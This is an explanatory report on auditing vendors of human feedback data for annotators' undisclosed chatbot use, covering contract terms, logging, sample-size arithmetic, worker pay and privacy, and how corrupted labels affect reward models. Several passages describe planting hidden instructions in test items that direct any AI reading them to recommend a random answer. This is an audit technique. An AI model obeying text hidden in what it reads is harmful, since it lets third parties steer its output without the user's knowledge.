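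The question should also be about a particular item, because "Have you ever used AI in this job?" measures the share of people who have used AI rather than the share of labels made with it. Asking each person about many items would give more data, but their repeated answers would undo the protection the die provides. Over ten questions, someone who always used AI would say yes about eight times, while someone who never did would say yes about twice.

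## What can a contract require of an annotation vendor?

Many AI developers buy human feedback from outside vendors instead of hiring annotators themselves. The vendor often runs the labelling software, keeps whatever logs exist and decides who does the work. An auditor who wants paste records from six months ago, or a clean arm picked at random from the production workforce, needs the vendor's cooperation. The developer can most easily secure that cooperation before signing the contract.

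### From the developer to the annotator

Hundreds of contractors work on Project Lily, an OpenAI project to improve ChatGPT. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that they read a real user's conversation, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and critique a set of replies. Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI, supplies reviewers for ChatGPT-related work. Crossing Hurdles has also recruited for Project Lily, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. There can therefore be two companies between OpenAI and the person whose judgment it is buying.

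A developer may also buy from several vendors at once. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post that reproduces a Guardian report, lists Accenture and, previously, Appen among the firms that have rated AI answers for Google. Some annotators also rent out their accounts, so the person registered with the vendor may not be the one doing the work.

Every company in the chain can forbid AI without knowing whether annotators comply, so a signed clause doesn't show how much AI they use. All the reviewers under ICML's LLM ban had chosen it or agreed to accept it, but 22.5% of those who answered a later survey admitted using an LLM.

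The number of dismissals isn't a good guide to AI use either. A vendor that dismisses 50 annotators for using AI may have more AI use than one that dismisses five, or it may just look harder for it.

### What the workers describe

Cox's September 2026 report in 404 Media, a technology news site, drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Some of these projects have more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another contractor shared what they said was their own termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

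Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects", and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. This describes Mercor's agreements with its workers, but not what Mercor owes OpenAI when it finds a violation, such as whether it must identify and replace the labels the worker already delivered.

Some contractors on these projects review other contractors' work for AI use. Their instructions forbid GPTZero and all other AI detectors as unreliable, and tell them to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". The signs they look for include repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Distrusting detectors is reasonable when someone's job is at stake, but reviewers who rely on signs like punctuation can also be wrong, and nobody has measured how often they are.

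HuffPost Greece summarises interviews with annotators that New Scientist published in June 2026. One worker, referred to as Alice, said that using AI was very common, although every company she had worked for had clear rules against it and tried to catch people. She didn't think the companies could stop it. In English excerpts that Infrapink posted on a forum, she says that "only the sloppiest of users" get caught and that she tells the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing.

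Another worker, "Bob", used AI against the rules at Outlier, an annotation platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier then promoted him to a role that included catching others who did the same. He looked through screenshots of workers' desktops, which the program Hubstaff took at random intervals. Some workers had ChatGPT open in another tab, and others had folders whose names revealed their AI use. He said that management wavered between mildly tolerating AI use and banning it outright.

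These accounts are testimony about how people use AI and how vendors respond, but a buyer can't use them to estimate how common AI use is. Cox invites contractors to get in touch in his articles, so his sources are partly self-selected. Alice, Bob and a third New Scientist interviewee, "Carol", had all used AI, and their impressions of other workers are based on the people they happened to work with.

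Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose answers at random, or deliberately picked the worst one. A ban on AI doesn't cover this, and a log that shows no sign of a chatbot wouldn't reveal it.

### The terms of a provenance clause

A provenance clause sets out how annotators may produce labels and what evidence the vendor must keep. Some of its terms have precedents in vendors' rules or in guidance for buyers. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance*, a nonprofit's draft for public comment, lists questions for companies to ask their vendors, but it is mainly about working conditions and doesn't cover annotators' use of AI. The middle column of the table below lists existing rules and guidance, and the right-hand column lists proposals.

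| Term | Existing rule or guidance | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Barred tools | Mercor bans LLMs "to complete projects"; reviewers on OpenAI projects may not use Grammarly or AI translation | A list of barred and permitted uses for each type of task |
| Logs | Partnership on AI suggests asking what data the vendor collects about workers, and how | Named fields, a deletion date and a rule for missing logs |
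| Subcontractors | Outlier says every contributor must pass an identity check | The same duties for every company in the chain |
| Inspection | Partnership on AI suggests regular reports from vendors on matters such as working hours | The buyer's right to see raw logs, choose samples and plant tests |
| Remedies | Mercor removes workers it confirms have used AI | Replacement of affected labels, with lower charges if the vendor reports them first |
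| Appeals | Partnership on AI suggests a grievance process, possibly run by a third party | A decision by someone outside the project, and back pay if the accusation was wrong |

A ban on using LLMs "to complete projects" is unclear about which uses it covers. Carol told New Scientist that she first had an AI check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income, and later put everything through an LLM. Some annotators might not count checking their work, translating a difficult passage or fixing the grammar of a comment as using AI to complete a task. Many search engines also show an AI-written answer above the results, so even permission to search needs a limit.

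The right rule on AI use depends on the task. A buyer who only needs a choice between two answers may not mind if the annotator uses AI to correct the spelling in an optional note, but one who trains on written critiques probably should mind, because AI editing can change what a comment means. If the contract allows some tools, it should require annotators to declare which ones they used for each item.

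The log should contain an item number, a coded annotator ID, the version of the guidelines, start and finish times, window changes and any tools the annotator declared. It should also record the length of each paste and whether the pasted text came from the task. For written feedback, the buyer may also want the edit history. The vendor should record any AI suggestions shown on its own labelling page. Otherwise, the buyer could blame annotators for influence that came from the vendor's tool.

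The vendor needs to keep logs long enough for the buyer to audit a delivery and for accused workers to respond. If the buyer has 60 days to audit and workers then have 30 days to appeal, the vendor could delete detailed logs after 90 days, except for items still in dispute. Counts and timings contain less personal information, so the vendor could keep them longer.

On a project like Lily, these terms also affect the privacy of ChatGPT's users. An annotator who pastes a conversation into another company's chatbot gives that company someone's private messages. Screenshots put another copy of the messages on the vendor's systems. OpenAI told Cox that it filters out personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledges that the filter can miss some of it. The buyer therefore has its own reason to bar outside chatbots and limit screenshots.

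A developer that supplies the items can plant hidden instructions and trap questions without the vendor's help. The contract should still permit these tests, so that the vendor can't later dispute the results by saying it never agreed to be tested. The vendor shouldn't know which items are tests, because it could then send them to its most careful annotators.

### Accepting or rejecting a delivery

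With a right to inspect, the buyer can check a random sample from each delivery and accept the delivery only if the sample contains no violations. If a share v of tasks break the rule, and the check never misses a violation, the chance that n tasks from a large delivery are all clean is (1 − v)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, the buyer needs

(1 − v)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 299 when 1% of tasks break the rule and n = 59 when 5% do. If the check has a catch rate below 100%, v in the formula becomes v × catch rate:

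| Tasks that break the rule | Catch rate 100% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |

Halving the catch rate roughly doubles the sample a buyer needs. Suppose a buyer assumed the check was perfect and looked at 299 tasks, but the true catch rate was 50%. If 1% of tasks broke the rule, the buyer would have a 78% chance of finding a violation. A clean sample would be good evidence that less than about 2% of tasks broke the rule, instead of less than 1%.

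Some checks detect far fewer than half of violations. Suppose monitoring software takes one screenshot at a random moment in every ten minutes, and an annotator has a chatbot on screen for 20 seconds each time they use it. Each use has a 1 in 30 chance of appearing in a screenshot. Someone who uses a chatbot 50 times in a week has an 82% chance of being caught at least once, so screenshots can expose habitual users. But if 1% of tasks involve a violation, a buyer relying on screenshots would need to check about 9,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of finding one.

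The test also needs a check that almost never raises false alarms. If nobody used AI, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag at least one of the 299 tasks 95% of the time, so the buyer would reject nearly every honest delivery. Planted phrases work because they very rarely match by coincidence, provided someone checks that the annotator didn't see the hidden text.

The buyer has to choose tasks at random from the whole delivery. Checking 30 tasks from each of ten annotators gives a sample of 300, but if one annotator in a hundred uses AI for every task and the rest never do, there is only about a 10% chance that the ten include anyone who does.

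Rejecting a delivery over a single violation is harsh on good vendors. If only 0.2% of a vendor's tasks break the rule, a buyer who checks 299 tasks without error will still reject the delivery 45% of the time. Checking 473 tasks and allowing one violation lowers that to 24%, while keeping the 95% chance of rejecting a delivery in which 1% of tasks break the rule.

How much AI use a buyer should accept depends on what the labels are for. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that even 10% human data is enough to avoid model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated content deteriorate badly. A developer paying for people's preferences needs a much stricter limit, because even AI use too limited to cause collapse could skew the preference data.

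### Why a vendor might not report violations

Suppose a vendor discovers that annotators used AI for 500 labels, and that replacing them would cost $5,000. If it says nothing, it pays only if the buyer finds out. With a 20% chance of discovery, silence is cheaper unless the penalty for hiding the problem is more than

$5,000 / 0.20 = $25,000

The buyer can encourage honesty by charging the vendor little for violations it reports and much more for those the buyer discovers. Better tests also reduce the penalty needed to deter violations. If the chance of discovery were 50%, a penalty above $10,000 would be enough.

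If the vendor decides what to log, large penalties give it a reason to log less, because without records it has no violations to report. The contract should therefore specify in advance which fields the vendor must log and treat tasks with missing logs as unverified. If technical faults cause some gaps, the buyer can allow a small percentage of missing logs and ask for an explanation when the vendor exceeds it.

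An annotator who used a chatbot for three difficult items probably won't admit it if that would mean losing the whole job. A contract could instead let annotators mark an item as too hard, or declare that they used AI, and still get paid for the time they spent. The buyer could then send the item to someone else. Some annotators would abuse this, so the buyer would need to watch for people who skip far more items than their colleagues.

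When an account is resold, someone other than its registered owner does the labeling. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in online groups that trade accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Workers in low-income countries can earn more on an account registered in Europe or North America, and they split the pay with its owner. They use residential proxies, which make their internet traffic appear to come from a home in the account's country. When a reporter posed as an owner and offered 40% of the earnings, one Kenyan worker replied that the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. Another person claimed to manage a team of workers and said the company had blocked 40 of his accounts.

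The reporters couldn't establish how common this is, and account sellers aren't reliable sources. One took $100 from the reporters for an account, then demanded another $50 without handing it over. Outlier didn't say directly whether it could be certain who was doing the work, but said it checks every contributor's identity, looks for signs of fraud, and investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

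If someone else is using an annotator's account, the vendor's agreement with the account's owner doesn't reliably show who made the labels. An annotator dismissed for using AI could return on a bought account. A buyer who collects five labels per item may think it has five independent judgments when one person, perhaps with one chatbot, supplied several of them. Spot checks of identity during the work would make it harder to use someone else's account than a single check at sign-up would, but they require vendors to collect more personal data.

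### Pay, surveillance and false accusations

Monitoring protects the buyer and also the annotators who do the work themselves. These annotators compete for tasks with people who finish faster by copying a chatbot's answers, and they are also affected if a client cancels a project over bad data. But workers have good reasons to object to a contract that adds surveillance without changing anything else about the job.

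Low pay and tight time limits can push workers towards using AI. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. More than half of those given an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The union has a stake in these results and the sample is small, but a communications expert called Victoria describes similar pressures in Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. She said her client sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over.

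A buyer can address pay in the same contract. Partnership on AI suggests timing a run-through of the task to check whether the pay covers all the work, including reading the instructions. If careful people need 12 minutes for a task and the vendor pays for eight, the buyer should expect shortcuts. Low pay is unlikely to be the only cause of AI use, though. International Business Times Australia reports that some of the OpenAI assignments paid more than $50 an hour, although the dismissed contractors may have earned less. The contractor who showed Cox the termination letter said they had felt no joy in the work.

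Records that vendors collect to catch AI use can also leak. Bianet reports that workers filed several class-action lawsuits against Mercor in April 2026, after a security breach at a third party exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. That month, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included invasive screen monitoring and unpaid waiting time. A settlement doesn't prove the claims, but both cases show why a buyer should ask for the least intrusive log that lets it answer its question.

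Partnership on AI suggests asking whether workers know exactly what data the vendor collects. For monitoring in ordinary production, the vendor could tell workers which fields it logs, who can see them and when it deletes them, without revealing which tasks are tests. It could also monitor only the labelling page and stop when the worker logs out.

Even accurate monitoring will produce some false accusations on a large project. Under the instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers must not tell workers why they suspect AI use, because an explanation would help people hide it. That is a real concern, but a worker who knows only that the vendor doubts the "authenticity" of their work can't offer a defence.

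An appeal could be fair without revealing secret tests to the worker. The worker would learn which tasks are in dispute, see their own log for those tasks and have a chance to explain, for example, that a pasted comment came from their notes. Someone who didn't make the original accusation would review all the evidence, including any secret test, and decide. The vendor would keep paying for completed work until that decision.

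Workers also need a way to complain without going through the vendor, which may be protecting its contract. According to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, people who label data often don't know which company the work is for, and the union's report warns that confidentiality agreements can deter workers from speaking up. The buyer could give every annotator the address of an outside complaints body and require the vendor to exempt complaints to that body from confidentiality. Annotators could also report to it that a manager had told them to use AI, or that the vendor had deleted logs before an audit.

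## How large must an audit be to find the influence that matters?

An audit big enough to find AI use in one label out of five can easily miss it in one out of twenty. Before choosing a sample size, the auditor therefore needs some idea of how much AI influence it takes to damage a model trained on the labels.

### How much corruption a reward model tolerates

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) comes closest to providing a published threshold. It studies choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped a choice they made. Wu secretly swapped some of the choices of 50 annotators on Prolific, who noticed only 9% of the swaps. A second experiment measured how swapped labels affect a reward model.

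Wu used HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 160,800 training pairs of answers, each labeled with the one a person preferred. Wu reversed the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, then trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Both were tested on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

The reward margin is how much higher, on average, the model scores the answer people preferred. According to a curve fitted to the results, reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and reversing 32.6% halved it for the larger one. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

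A little arithmetic shows how the two measures can come apart. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. Reversing a random 20% of the labels lowers this to

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

A reward model trained on these labels should still rank A first, so its accuracy on the pair stays the same. But the margin it learns, the logarithm of the odds, falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

Halving every score would leave the ranking of answers unchanged, so halving the margin doesn't make a reward model half as useful. Wu therefore also had the smaller model's corrupted versions pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted version. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Even at 50% corruption, the model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers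 to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

By this standard, AI use looks almost harmless. If the AI would match the annotator on 80% of labels, as in the first example of 1,000 preferences, annotators would have to copy the AI's answer on about four in five labels to change 16.3% of all labels.

### Why copied labels may do more damage

Unlike Wu's random reversals, labels copied from an AI shift the data in a consistent direction. Suppose people choose at random between two equally good answers, one longer than the other. If annotators copy 20% of their labels from an AI that always picks the longer answer, 10% of the labels change and the longer answer wins 60% of the time. Reversing a random 10% of the labels would leave it at 50%, so only the copied labels teach the reward model to favour length.

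Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give a formula for this difference. When a developer trains on N labels from an AI, the expected squared error of each training step is

B² + σ²/N

where σ² measures how much the training signal varies from one label to the next, and B is how far the AI's labels pull the model, on average, from where people's labels would. More labels shrink the second term but not the first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias.

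Collecting several labels per item doesn't help if the annotators all lean the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about annotators under shared stress, and it applies equally to annotators who use the same chatbot. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements of the effect.

The effect also depends on which labels change. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from its uncorrupted version, compared with 23% when the reversed pairs had the largest margins. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that annotators disagree most on complex or ambiguous prompts, and they are probably most tempted to ask a chatbot about those. Wu's test exaggerates the danger of copying, though,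 because it reversed every close pair, whereas an AI would agree with the annotator on many of them.

### Training on labels that an AI made

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, compared models trained on human labels with models trained on labels from GPT-4o. They used HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the model they had started from:

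| Who made the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Training on GPT-4o's labels gave no improvement over the starting model on HH-RLHF, but on summaries its labels were only one point worse than people's. A threshold measured on one task may therefore not work for another. The judge was also an AI, so if it shares GPT-4o's preferences, the table understates the harm from using AI labels.

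Another comparison gives less reason to think that AI errors are worse than random ones. In a dialogue experiment in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, reversing 40% of the labels at random lowered the trained model's win rate from 68.0% to 55.3%. In a separate run, the labels came from a small AI, and the win rate fell from 83.7% to 72.3%. The small AI disagreed on 38% of pairs with a stronger AI that stood in for people. The two losses are about the same size, but the runs had different judges, and a small model's mistakes may be closer to random noise than those of the chatbots annotators use.

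None of these experiments varied the share of labels copied from a capable chatbot, so they don't give a threshold for the case an auditor faces, and the developer has to choose one. A 20% AI-use share might be tolerable for summaries, while 5% could be too much for preferences about contested values.

### Labels needed to compare agreement

Take the earlier comparison, in which labels match a reference AI 60% of the time in the clean arm and 95% in the AI arm. A 20% AI-use share raises the match rate in production to 67%. The number of labels needed in each of the clean and production arms is

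n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the match rates in the two arms. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| AI-use share | Match rate in production | Labels per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67.0% | about 740 |
| 10% | 63.5% | about 3,020 |
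| 5% | 61.75% | about 12,200 |

Halving either the AI-influenced share to be detected or the gap between the AI arm and the clean arm roughly quadruples the sample needed. The gap is smaller on easy tasks, where unaided annotators often give the AI's answer anyway, so these tasks need larger audits. If unaided annotators already matched the AI on 80% of items, detecting a 20% share would take about 2,630 labels per arm. Having both arms label the same items can reduce these numbers, because some items get the AI's answer in both.

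These samples are enough to detect AI use but not to measure it well. With 740 labels per arm, an estimate of 20% has a 95% interval of about 6% to 34%. Narrowing that interval to five points either side of the estimate would take about 5,800 labels per arm, even if the auditor knew the AI arm's 95% figure exactly.

### Labels from the same annotator

The formula treats every label as independent, but labels by one annotator resemble each other. Someone whose tastes are close to the AI's will match it often, and someone who always uses a chatbot will match it nearly every time. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if an annotator's labels are no more alike than anyone else's and 1 if they all behave identically. If each annotator supplies m labels, the sample has to grow by a factor of

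1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 labels each and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The requirement for a 20% share rises from 740 to about 2,550 labels per arm, and for a 5% share from 12,200 to about 42,000. Spreading the work over more people is much more efficient:

| Labels per annotator | Growth factor | Labels per arm | Annotators per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | about 890 | 178 |
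| 10 | 1.45 | about 1,070 | 107 |
| 50 | 3.45 | about 2,550 | 51 |
| 200 | 10.95 | about 8,100 | 41 |

With fewer than 37 annotators per arm, no number of labels would be enough.

The correlation depends on how annotators use AI. If a fifth of them copy every label and the rest copy none, that alone produces a correlation of about 0.09 in the production arm. With 50 labels per annotator, the growth factor there is 5.3. An auditor should estimate the correlation from a pilot and calculate the final margins from differences between annotators, instead of treating each label as independent evidence. Annotators who share a manager or guidelines may also resemble each other, which further reduces the independent evidence.

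A few annotators can also have a large effect on the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators were not known to be using AI, but the same could happen if heavy AI users handled a large part of one kind of task.

### Sampling by vendor, language and task

The average share of AI-influenced labels can be low even when one batch is badly affected. Suppose a dataset consists of 20 equal batches, and annotators used AI for 60% of the labels in one batch and 2% in the others. The overall share is 4.9%, which would take more than 12,000 labels per arm to detect. In the bad batch, the match rate is 81%, and distinguishing that from a match rate of 60% would take only about 70 labels per arm.

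The auditor therefore divides the dataset into groups, called strata, before drawing the sample. Vendor is an obvious choice because suspected AI use differed widely between Xu and Malkin's two platforms. Language matters because it can affect AI use and detectors' error rates. Task type and difficulty matter because people may use AI only for the work they find hard. Each stratum needs its own clean labels, since unaided annotators may match the AI 60% of the time on chat and 75% on summaries. To get an overall figure, the auditor weights each stratum's result by its share of the dataset.

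Testing many batches makes false positives more likely. If nobody used AI, 20 tests with a 5% chance of a false positive each would still have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Dividing the 5% among the batches fixes this but raises the number of labels needed to find the bad batch from 70 per arm to about 135. Over 20 batches that is 2,700 labels per arm, before any allowance for clustering. Detecting milder AI use in smaller batches quickly becomes too expensive, so the auditor has to decide in advance which groups are worth testing separately.

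### Cheap flags and costly checks

Two-stage sampling saves money by applying a cheap flag to every label and a costly check to a random few. Suppose logs show suspicious copying for 10% of the labels, and a reviewer can establish whether AI was involved by going through the full edit history and screen recording. (This is optimistic, since a recording misses a second device.) The reviewer finds AI use in 60% of the flagged labels checked and 5% of the unflagged ones, so

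AI-use share = 10% × 60% + 90% × 5% = 10.5%

Checking only the flagged labels would have given an estimate of 6%. Most of the checks should go to unflagged labels, because there are nine times as many of them and any AI use among them counts for more. With 200 checks on flagged labels and 800 on unflagged ones, the margin of error is ±1.5 percentage points. A random sample that ignored the flags would need about 1,560 checks to achieve the same margin.

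More flags can't make up for too few checks. Frankel and colleagues prove a similar limit for training. When a method uses a few human labels to remove the bias from many AI labels, the number of human labels sets a floor on its error. Adding AI labels can't lower the error past that floor unless the two kinds of label carry essentially the same information. Frankel and colleagues get below the floor by accepting some bias, which may be worthwhile when training a model but would defeat the purpose of an audit.

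Human labels collected for an audit can also help repair the dataset. In the dialogue experiment with 40% of labels reversed, the researchers restored the correct labels for a random fifth of the data and used them to estimate and subtract the bias in the rest. This raised the win rate from 55.3% to 67.1%, close to the 68.0% reached when all the labels were correct.

### A worked audit of 100,000 labels

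Suppose a developer buys 100,000 pairwise preferences, half from vendor A and half from vendor B, and assigns pairs to the vendors at random. Each vendor has 1,000 annotators who supply 50 labels each. The auditor uses three methods:

- Logs from ordinary production show how often an annotator copied the task and left the page before choosing.
- A clean arm at each vendor supplies 4,000 labels, ten from each of 400 annotators drawn at random. They match the reference AI 60% of the time at both vendors.
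- Hidden instructions in 2,000 extra test pairs per vendor tell any AI to recommend an answer picked by coin toss. If annotators choose it 60% of the time instead of 50%, the AI-use share is at least (60 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 20%.

The invented results are:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs: labels with suspicious copying | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Clean arm: AI-use share if annotators copied outright | 10% | 30% | 20% |
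| Clean arm: minimum changed-label share | 3.5% | 10.5% | 7% |
| Hidden instructions: minimum AI-use share | 4% | 20% | 12% |

The logs and the clean arm disagree for individual vendors, but the differences happen to cancel out in the average, so the two appear to agree perfectly in the last column.

Vendor A's four figures are consistent because they measure different things. The 35% includes every time someone copied the task and left, including times when they used a translator or ignored the chatbot's advice. The 10% is how far the labels moved towards the AI's answers overall. If all the copying was to a chatbot, the annotators who did it moved a little under a third of the way to its answers on average. The 3.5% is the minimum share of labels that changed, and the 4% includes only cases in which the hidden text reached an AI and affected the choice. With 2,000 test pairs, that 4% could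 also be due to chance.

The auditor can test whether the logged visits explain the 3.5-point rise in agreement. If they account for all of it, the 35% of labels with suspicious copying should match the AI about 10 points more often than unaided labels on similar items, since 35% × 10 = 3.5. If agreement rose just as much among labels with no copying, something else caused the rise.

Vendor B's figures contradict each other. The share of labels changed by AI can't exceed the share for which AI was used, yet the logs show AI use at 5%, while the clean arm shows that at least 10.5% of labels changed, with a margin of about two points either way.

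Careless work in the clean arm could have created a false difference by lowering that arm's agreement with the AI. But the estimate from the hidden instructions doesn't depend on the clean arm, and it shows AI use of 20% or more, with a margin of about four points. It is therefore more likely that the logs missed some AI use. The more plausible causes are faulty logging or an AI assistant built into the browser, which can read the page without the annotator copying text or leaving the page. Phone photos of the screen can't explain the gap between the logs and the hidden instructions, because they wouldn't capture the hidden text. The auditor should check for both plausible causes before drawing conclusions about the annotators.

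The developer can test separately whether vendor B's labels would harm a model by training a reward model on each vendor's 50,000 labels. Pairwise accuracy is too insensitive for this test, but comparing the scores of individual answers worked better in Wu's experiment. With one clean and one corrupted model, a statistical test detected the 10% corruption 64% of the time, and a test using five of each detected it clearly. The developer should therefore train several models per vendor and look at where their scores differ. If vendor B's models consistently give higher scores to the longer or more flattering answers that the reference AI also prefers, they have probably learned the AI's preferences from the labels.
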